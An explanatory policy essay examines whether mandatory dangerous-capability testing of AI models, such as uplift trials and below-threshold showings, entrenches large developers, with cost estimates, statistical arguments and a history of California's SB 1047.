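# Do testing burdens on AI developers entrench the largest companies?

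## The argument that testing burdens favour large AI developers

In AI regulation, a testing burden is a developer's duty to produce evidence about its model's dangerous capabilities, along with the cost of producing it. Under some proposals, a company could sell or publish a new model only after testing showed that the model could not, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Critics argue that such rules shelter the largest AI companies from competition, since few others can afford the tests.

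The same testing requirement can burden a small developer more than a large one. Suppose a regulator requires an uplift trial before release, a four-month experiment that compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. A trillion-dollar company that employs biologists, security engineers and a compliance department can assign a team to the trial and keep selling its older models in the meantime. A startup with twelve employees and enough money for nine months must hire people to run the trial and has nothing to sell until the results are in, so it may run out of money before it releases anything.

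### What the developer has to show

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which extra duties or a bar on release apply. Evidence that a model does not reach that level, called a below-threshold showing, is difficult to produce because the developer has to show that an ability is absent. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have tested it badly. Good testers therefore try to get the model's best performance through elicitation, which can involve better prompts, software tools, extra computing time or further training. If testing draws out less than the model can do, which is called under-elicitation, a low score does not prove a low capability. A careful regulator will want proof of thorough elicitation as well as low scores, and it is hard to say when elicitation has been thorough enough.

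The case for making developers do the testing is that they have the model, the records of its training, and the staff and computers to test it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on American aircraft type certification, lists this gap in knowledge between firms and government among its reasons for requiring firms to demonstrate safety. Businesses that build on someone else's model are less able to test it because they often have less expertise and money, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI*, and because they cannot see the developer's proprietary information.

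Carpenter and Ezell call the strictest version of the idea "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to run tests before a step such as release, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than they would. Most of the cost comes from the tests, and little from the agency's decision.

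American law has so far stopped short of this. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with government evaluators and specified that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet senior economic advisers to the same administration have argued that models should be released only after they are shown to be safe, according to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026). The American dispute is therefore mostly about rules that legislators might still write.

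### The premises

Two more terms are needed to state the critics' case. An incumbent is a company already established at the front of the market when a rule takes effect. Entrenchment is a rule's effect of making it harder for new or small developers to compete with incumbents, whatever the rule's purpose. Critics rarely spell out every step of the argument, but it needs five premises:

1. Showing that a model is below a capability threshold is costly.
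2. The cost is largely fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
3. Small developers cannot raise the money beforehand or recover it afterwards.
4. The rule applies to small developers.
5. Having fewer competitors is a real loss.

A fixed testing cost is a larger burden for developers with smaller training budgets. A $1 million set of tests would add 0.1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train and 10% to the cost of one that took $10 million. It would double the cost of a model that took $1 million. In practice, testing costs will not be completely fixed. A very capable model may need more tests in more fields, while a weak one may do so badly on an inexpensive screening test that it doesn't need an uplift trial. Much of the argument therefore depends on how far testing costs fall for weaker models, which is an empirical question.

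The cost of testing is hardest to recover for developers who do not sell access to their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it and the developer cannot recall it. That developer may earn nothing from most users, and a regulator may want stronger evidence before a release that nobody can undo. Even a startup with paying customers has to spare staff for the work. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, raised this problem with a draft of the European Union's AI Act that required technical documentation for high-risk systems from companies of every size. A startup with a handful of employees that put two of them on the documentation would have much of its workforce doing paperwork for a product that few people used. Schrepel and Pentland reasoned from the draft's text and did not survey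 startups, but a duty to run experiments would presumably be a heavier burden than a duty to write documents.

The drafters of a testing rule can choose whether it applies to small developers. A compute threshold limits the rule to models trained with more than a set number of calculations (FLOP, or floating-point operations). A size exemption frees developers below a set level of compute, revenue or spending from some or all duties. Schrepel and Pentland call thresholds that single out large players "a satisfactory solution", though they oppose rules that "force licensing" without strict necessity. Under such a threshold, a twelve-person startup may never have to deal with the regulator. But the exemption is safe only if small developers' models are harmless, and a growing company loses it at about the time it starts to compete seriously with the incumbents.

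In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) list the usual harms of monopoly, such as higher prices and restricted supply, and add the less familiar one that an economy running largely on one model shares that model's faults. They also give a reason to tolerate concentration. Competing firms may rush products out and spend less on safety research, whereas a dominant producer has more reason to consider the risks of its own systems. A defender of testing could accept some loss of competition on those grounds. Testing rules are meant to keep dangerous models off the market, so only the loss of developers whose models were safe but who could not afford to show it should count against the rules.

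### Fixed cost, delay and capture

Besides imposing fixed costs, testing can cause delays that entrench large developers even when the tests are cheap. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would need the regulator's authorisation before starting. During training, the developer and regulator would draw up a list of requirements and plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing deployment. A newcomer would have to get through this process on its investors' money alone, without the income an incumbent earns from existing products.

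Queues would make the wait longer, because few people can run these tests well. Some proposals would route developers through an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by government to assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. If there are few IVOs, a company that brings them several models a year is a better customer than a startup with one. Reputation may matter too. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation, a firm in good standing with the regulator can expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait, while a new firm has no standing yet.

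Lost time may also be hard to make up. Schrepel and Pentland describe a feedback loop in which models with more users improve faster and so attract more users. This can turn an early lead into lasting dominance, though they expect the loop to weaken as models mature. While it is strong, a newcomer that has to wait four months loses sales and also the improvements that users would have brought to its model in that time.

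Regulatory capture occurs when firms steer the regulation that governs them towards their own interests and away from the public's. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of capture to AI. The name refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which made them respectable, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet.

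In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, many of them sincere by R Street's own account, and the bootleggers are incumbent AI companies under competitive pressure. R Street says quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. These companies would gain from a rule that raised their rivals' costs. Officials rely on them for advice because they know more about their systems than legislators do. The companies can use that reliance to shape the legal categories that determine who bears the costs, while startups that do not yet exist have no lobbyists to represent them.

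Large AI companies therefore have a motive and an opportunity to seek testing rules that burden their rivals, but their public statements do not settle whether they have done so. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company might ask for these rules to burden its rivals or because it is worried about its own technology.

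A testing rule can also entrench incumbents without regulatory capture. If a legislature ignored every AI company, took advice only from disinterested scientists and passed a strict release test with no size exemption, a twelve-person startup would still close. Critics can therefore argue that a rule entrenches large companies without proving that its makers had bad motives. The regulator's own convenience may also favour large companies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may be more workable in an industry of a few large firms, because officials can keep track of them.

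### Who makes the showing and who pays for it

Discussions of testing burdens often confuse who bears the burden of proof with who pays for the tests. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) quotes the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who write that under a licensing system, products are unlawful until the developer "has proven otherwise". If tests are inconclusive, such a system keeps the model off the market, whereas a system that requires the government to show that a model is dangerous allows its release.

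A legislature can decide who pays for testing separately from whether a model must pass before release. A state could test every model for free in a public laboratory and still ban release until a model is shown to be safe. A startup would then save the fee, but it would still have to wait for a place in the laboratory, and an unclear result would still block its model. A state could instead make developers, including small ones, pay for tests and report the results, but let them release their models whatever those results were. Public funding answers the objection about fixed costs, but it does much less to reduce delay, and it may lengthen the queue if the public laboratory is short of staff.

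### Where critics and defenders disagree

Zhang makes the strongest claim against licensing, calling it an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many would-be entrants. He is writing about bias, misinformation and offensive content in chatbot output, and he argues that competition already pushes companies to reduce them. That is plausible for faults that customers notice and dislike, but less so for help with a biological weapon, because the customer wants that help and the harm falls on other people. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, warns more cautiously that licensing may burden developers that have fewer resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate market power in a handful of companies. R Street would prefer private governance, with insurers and standards bodies competing to vouch for models. Insurers would presumably also want test results,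 so some of the fixed cost would remain.

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, objects to release tests for a different reason. He doubts they would work at all, because the risks are broad, a model has many uses and the technology changes quickly. If he is right, the tests would reduce competition, even if only slightly, for very little gain in safety.

Defenders of testing reply that its cost is trivial compared with that of building a frontier model. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimates that a good set of evaluations costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini. She wrote for the Center for AI Policy, which had proposed licensing, and described the figure as a rough calculation that could be well off without changing her conclusion. She argues that training costs have already concentrated the market and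 that competition law is the remedy. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, also describes training costs as a barrier, one that forces AI startups to cooperate with big technology firms for computing power and access to users.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the compute threshold. He expects compliance to be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development" and notes that the rule would not apply to smaller training runs. He argues that no startup, university group or open-source project could raise the money for the frontier runs it would cover.

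These replies hold for a rule confined to the most expensive models. Wilson's percentage is a share of Gemini's training budget, and it would be much higher for a company that spent a few million dollars. R Street describes a market in which new entrants are matching the leaders, while Belfield describes a frontier that almost nobody can afford to reach. A testing rule at the frontier would have few small competitors to exclude if Belfield is right, but many if R Street is. Vipra and Korinek found intense competition just behind the frontier even in 2023. Belfield says his case depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. If better algorithms let small groups build highly capable models cheaply, a compute threshold would miss some dangerous models, and lowering it to catch them would impose testing on the developers who can least afford it.

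## What it costs to show that a model is below a threshold

Public prices for AI tests range from less than a dollar to about $3 million. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer would need several kinds of test. Automated tests cost less when the model is weak, because weak models are usually cheaper to run, but a trial with human volunteers costs about the same whichever model they use.

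### Automated tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which a developer can run on any model. The most detailed public accounts of cost cover benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model and $1.84 per attempt. None of the nine benchmarks measures help with weapons, so these figures give only a rough idea of what a safety test of similar length would cost.

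Kapoor and colleagues ran each setup once. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared formats for test results, argues in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) that one run is weak evidence because agents' results vary between runs. Running each setup eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. Repeated runs matter particularly for dangerous capabilities, since a criminal may be able to try a task eight times and need only one success.

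The cost of testing depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (pieces of words), and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. A full run of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, cost from $7.80 to $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. That is well below $4,400, partly because Kapoor and colleagues tested models in more than one software setup. Spending more also doesn't reliably improve elicitation. On GAIA, one setup scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686, so a regulator can't treat heavy spending as proof of thorough testing.

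Tests with longer tasks cost more to run. MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours for each, costs about $5,500 per pass. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per pass, so eight passes would cost more than $75,000.

Researchers have found ways to shorten benchmarks, but these work best on the simplest ones. Static tests, in which a model answers questions without using tools, can be made 100 to 200 times shorter and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to Hugging Face. Agent tests can be made only 2 to 3.5 times shorter. The method for agents keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. That makes it a poor fit for safety testing, because a regulator worried about a rare and dangerous skill would want to keep the tasks that almost no agent has solved. A shortened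 test can also rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is below a fixed threshold.

Staff time can cost more than the computing. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it, and that the software cut this to hours. At a person-week each, setting up nine benchmarks would cost about $52,000 if an engineer costs $300,000 a year, more than the $36,000 for running all nine eight times. A startup can use the shared software as easily as a large company can.

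The cost of testing also changes over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the prices of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Each year, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Automated testing is therefore getting cheaper for a developer whose model matches last year's leaders and more expensive for the leaders themselves. This weakens the critics' premise that a small developer pays about as much as a large one, at least for automated testing.

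### Elicitation, further training and human baselines

The remaining parts depend more on people, and developers' own spending on them does not appear to be public. Before testing begins, someone has to turn the legal threshold into something measurable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that can give an amateur "meaningful" help in building a biological weapon, and so cause much more harm. Testers must decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful, which takes a lot of specialist work. A small developer could reuse these decisions if a regulator or a larger company published them.

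The main cost of expert elicitation is salaries. Five specialists working for four months would cost $500,000, assuming each earns $300,000 a year. Among other things, they would read through the model's failures and check whether it would have succeeded with a better setup. A weak model may need less of this work, but testers can't be sure of that until they try.

Training a model further before testing it costs more for larger models. Testers might train a model on biology papers, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then measure what it can do. If the extra training used 1% of the computing that went into the original training, it would cost about $17,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and $1.7 million for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, at $2.50 per chip-hour. Developers of open-weight models have the strongest reason to include this step, because anyone can retrain their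 models after release.

If a threshold refers to expert performance, testers need a human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline for RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering, comes from 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost up to about $85,000. In biology, creating the benchmark itself can be expensive. An organiser of a large uplift trial, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million.

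Later developers can reuse a benchmark and its human scores for little more than the cost of running their own model, but this saves money only while the benchmark is hard enough. The same organiser notes that models beat most biology benchmarks within months, after which developers need a harder test to show that a model is low-risk. A developer whose model is still worse than experts can keep using the old benchmark.

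### Uplift trials

The uplift trial is likely to be the most expensive part for most developers. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models helped beginners do laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

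The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce.

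This result is reassuring, but it only loosely bounds how much the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced completion by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Other measures suggested that the models helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the interval still included no effect.

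A regulator that wanted a tighter bound would need a larger trial. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, by the usual formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Such a trial would be more than three times as large as Active Site's.

Beginners may also fail to get the best from a model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The trial measured how models and their users performed together, which is the right thing to measure if the concern is beginners in 2025. It is a weaker guide to what skilled users could do, and the models are now well over a year old.

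The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. The organiser considers a shortage of talent a bigger barrier than money, especially a shortage of people who can run the operation well. Four people spent more than a year on it. The twelve-person startup described earlier would have to commit a third of its staff to do the same, and it might not employ anyone with the right skills. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, so a developer that started a trial when it finished a model might not get the results until rivals had released better ones.

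Most of the trial's costs were fixed, and the organiser says that adding another model for recruited participants to use is straightforward. A small developer that joins a pooled trial therefore pays only a fraction of the fixed cost it would pay to run its own. The organiser suggests running trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. This would work for models whose safeguards the company can tighten later if a trial finds a problem, but not for releases that nobody can undo.

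### Why ruling out costs more than ruling in

A single success can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, provided testers can reproduce it. Failures are harder to interpret. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no successes in n attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n.

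*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026) applies this "rule of three" to AI safety tests. If about 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%, and if about 3,000 all fail, it is 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many attempts. The total cost is trivial for a short automated task but substantial when each attempt takes hours of computing. The costs in the table are the average prices given above multiplied by the number of attempts.

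| Type of attempt | Price of one | 300 attempts (rate below 1%) | 3,000 attempts (rate below 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $550 | $5,500 |
| One MLE-Bench competition | $73 | $22,000 | $220,000 |
| One PaperBench replication | $475 | $143,000 | $1.4 million |
| One ARC-AGI task with o3 at a high setting | $3,000 | $900,000 | $9 million |

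Human trials cost even more. If none of the 77 people in Active Site's AI group had completed the core tasks, the upper bound on the completion rate would still have been about 4%. At $12,400 per participant, an AI group of 300 people would cost $3.7 million, not including a comparison group.

Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on how often people can try. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator who expects many determined users will therefore want evidence that the success rate per attempt is much lower, which takes correspondingly more tests.

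The attempts also have to be independent, and benchmark questions often aren't, because test writers tend to produce many versions of the same question. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Kaur shows that if questions come in families of 25, a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family makes 300 questions equivalent to only about 88 independent ones. The tester would need more than 1,000 such questions to reach the original bound.

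The bound holds only for the elicitation method that the testers used, and running the same poor prompt more times does not fix under-elicitation. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means trying the same method on a model known to have the capability. If the method fails to elicit the capability there, its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Large developers often build such reference models, though Kaur finds that they almost never report how well their methods work on them. A startup may have no model with the dangerous capability, and may not be able to get access to another developer's.

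Skilled elicitation can reduce the number of trials needed. In an illustration by Kaur, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries. A developer can thus spend less on computing and more on experts, but this may not help a small company if experts are scarcer than computing.

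Kaur also warns against treating clean results as worthless. When a test uses 520 independent prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. A modest test is enough to show that a common fault is absent. Costs become prohibitive when a rule demands the same confidence about a rare fault, as rules on catastrophic harm are likely to.

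### The cheap route for weak models

A developer can avoid most of this expense if its model fails at something easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer basic laboratory questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through building a virus. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes dangerous-capability tests in general as measuring performance on proxy tasks, partly because running the real task from start to finish may be unethical or too expensive. The proxies are most useful when the model does badly on them, because a high score leaves the tester unsure whether the model could also do the rest of the real task.

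Until recently, AI companies could help rule out risk by citing biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts, according to METR. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialties, so the leading companies could no longer make that argument. A startup with a much weaker model may still be able to make it.

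Prerequisite tests can also provide strong statistical evidence from few attempts. Testers divide a dangerous task into milestones that an agent must pass in order, prepare a starting point just before each one, and let the agent try it several times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the agent's chance of completing the task when every attempt fails. If the chance of passing each of four milestones is p, the chance of passing all four is p⁴, so a loose bound on each milestone gives a tight bound on the whole task.

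If the agent fails ten times at each of the four milestones, the milestone method puts its chance of an uninterrupted pass at no more than about 1 in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 failures. Even at PaperBench's $475 per attempt, the 40 milestone tests would cost $19,000, though the developer would also have to pay for preparing the starting points.

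The bound weakens when an agent can save its progress. With B attempts and a small p, the chance of finishing the task is roughly Bp⁴ if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. In the example of 40 failures, the testers could certify a completion chance below 1% for up to 169 attempts if the agent must start over, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Keeping progress will often be the realistic assumption, because a computer intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after failing at the next step.

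The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot bypass a milestone and does no better in real use than it does from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check the link between prepared and real conditions. A developer would need an expert in the relevant field to vouch for that link, which costs more than the runs but far less than an uplift trial.

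A second inexpensive method is to compare the new model with a stronger one that has already passed. The European Union's rules give some relief to models similar to a cleared one. If the cleared model is better at every relevant skill, the new one should also be below the threshold. Testers only need to rank the two models, which shortened static tests do well. HELM, a 2022 set of static tests from Stanford, cost up to $10,926 per model to run through a paid service. A version one-hundredth the size would cost about $110.

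The comparison can mislead if regulators cleared the stronger model because of its safeguards. A weaker model without those safeguards might give more dangerous help. A small model trained mainly on virology could also be worse than the cleared model overall but better at the one skill that matters. The tests would have to cover that skill, and a shortened test won't reliably separate two models that score about the same.

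Small developers may not be able to rely on cheap, easy tests for long after a capability first appears. Cottier argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that once a frontier model acquires a capability, the cost of using it falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues note that open-weight models seem to follow the frontier by a few months to a year. As cheaper models become capable enough that easy tests can no longer rule out danger, their developers will face the same expensive tests as the leaders, with much smaller budgets.

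### The share of a developer's budget

The prices above can be combined into an illustrative budget for testing a model too capable for the cheap route. Three of the figures come from Active Site, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and PaperBench, and the others are assumptions.

| Part of the showing | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | $1,900,000 | Active Site's trial |
| Expert elicitation | $500,000 | Assumed: five specialists for four months |
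| Further training | $174,000 | Assumed: 1% of the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP model |
| Human baseline | $85,000 | Assumed: 71 eight-hour attempts at $150 an hour |
| PaperBench or a similar test, eight passes | $76,000 | $9,500 per pass |
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight passes | $36,000 | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| Security, legal review and repeated tests | $229,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $3,000,000 | |

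The $3 million package costs nearly 13 times the $235,000 that Wilson estimated for a good set of evaluations, mostly because it includes an uplift trial. This is consistent with Cottier's suggestion that thorough and timely evaluation may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. For a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, the package adds 0.3%, so Wilson's conclusion that testing is a trivial cost at the frontier still holds. It adds 15% for a developer that spends $20 million and 300% for one that spends $1 million.

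Laws often define their scope by training compute, which can be converted into dollars. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the price that Hugging Face uses for Nvidia's H100, then training with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs $1.7 million. The cost rises in proportion to compute, to $17 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $174 million at 10²⁶. The $3 million package would add 173%, 17% and 1.7% to these costs, respectively.

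Chip prices have changed since then. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, by contrast, points to a sudden surplus of computing power. The package's share of a 10²⁵ FLOP training bill falls only from 17% to 12% as the hourly price rises from $2.50 to $3.53. Cheaper chips raise the share because they make training less expensive but barely change the price of a trial with human volunteers.

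The content of the package makes far more difference. The next table compares four levels of testing at the November price of $2.95. The lowest is the nine agent benchmarks alone, as a stand-in for a screening test. The second is the package without an uplift trial, and the third is the full package. The highest replaces Active Site's trial with one of 500 people, assuming the same cost per participant. This somewhat overstates the cost of the larger trial, because many of a trial's costs are fixed.

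| Training compute | Training bill | Screening only ($36,000) | No uplift trial ($1.1 million) | Full package ($3 million) | Larger trial ($7.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.0 million | 1.8% | 54% | 146% | 356% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $20.5 million | 0.18% | 5.4% | 15% | 36% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $205 million | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

These percentages overstate testing's share of a developer's full spending on a model, because the training bill leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Less efficient training would also lower the percentages. If chips did half as many useful operations a second, the training bill would double and every percentage in the table would halve.

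The figures also leave out the cost of waiting. A twelve-person startup that pays $300,000 a year for each employee spends $300,000 a month whether or not it can release its model. A four-month trial would use up another $1.2 million, more than a third of the price of the package.

For a developer of a given size, the cost depends most on what evidence the regulator will accept. For a 10²⁴ FLOP model, a screening test costs about 2% as much as training, while the full package costs almost one and a half times as much as training.

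## Laws that ask the developer to show a model is not dangerous

The burden of showing that a model falls below a danger threshold depends on what the law requires the developer to show, when, and what happens if it can't. In 2024, California's legislature considered several versions of this duty in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above a certain size pose special risks, but lets developers argue that their models do not. China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, but the tests mostly concern the content of the answers.

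### California's positive safety determination

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any others likely to match them on common benchmarks. It set no minimum training cost, so it would have covered a startup that found a cheap way to match a frontier model.

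Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes people might make to the model after training.

The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable any of several harms that would be much more difficult to cause without such a model. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to elicit it.

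A developer could make the determination in two ways. Before training, it could do so if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another model with a positive determination. Otherwise, the developer had to test the finished model and could make the determination if the results supported it.

The comparison was cheap, but it would have helped few developers at first. A model above 10²⁶ FLOP would rarely score lower than a smaller one, so one developer would have had to get a large model through full testing before others could compare theirs with it. If the leading models turned out to have hazardous capabilities, developers following the leaders would have had no large model to compare theirs with.

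The bill required the developer to sign the pre-training determination under penalty of perjury. For a violation, the state's Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for repeat violations, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. Because the penalties were a share of development cost, they were no heavier in proportion for a small developer. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

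A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model, but it took on further duties. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, it had to add safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a listed harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

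Developers of open-weight models cannot filter requests or ban users once the weights are public, so for them the positive safety determination was nearly a condition of release.

By 16 April, the bill was called the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the determination was called a "limited duty exemption". Developers no longer had to consider before training whether a model qualified, because "shall" had been changed to "may". A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. Other changes made the bill stricter. The perjury penalty now extended to the certificate after testing and to annual certificates, and the comparison required the new model to have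 no greater general capability than the reference model.

### What startups and open-source developers objected to

Much of the criticism concerned the timing of the certificate. Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents startups, called certifying a model before training it "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* described the exemption as a guarantee against misuse that developers would have to give before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because developers could not test a model without training it, or train it without the exemption.

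The Chamber's reading was wrong, because a developer without the exemption could train its model if it accepted the other duties. The coalition also overstated the standard, since the bill called for developers to exclude a danger "reasonably" and excused honest errors. Engine's objection was stronger, because a developer planning the most capable model yet could not know what it would be able to do. A developer well behind the frontier could predict this better, because other companies would already have trained and tested similar models.

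Some critics warned that the oath could send developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024) replied in July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an incorrect prediction would not be a crime. In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, still objected to the oath. Company officers would have to swear to judgements about the size of possible harms and the risk that safeguards would fail. The firm expected startups to pay outside lawyers, who would advise them to list every conceivable risk, while large software companies already had "armies of lawyers".

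Wiener's reply addresses the fear of prison but not the cost of legal advice, which a cautious startup would want either way. That cost is largely fixed, but it is small next to the cost of training a model that the bill covered. Legal fees of $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model.

By June, the bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. Wiener said this excluded startups altogether. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million line "largely meaningless", since several startups in its own portfolio had raised more than that to train models. The bill exempted the twelve-person company with nine months of money but not a startup able to spend $100 million on one model, so each claim was true of some startups. The larger startup could afford the tests, because the $3 million package priced earlier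 would add 3% to its computing costs.

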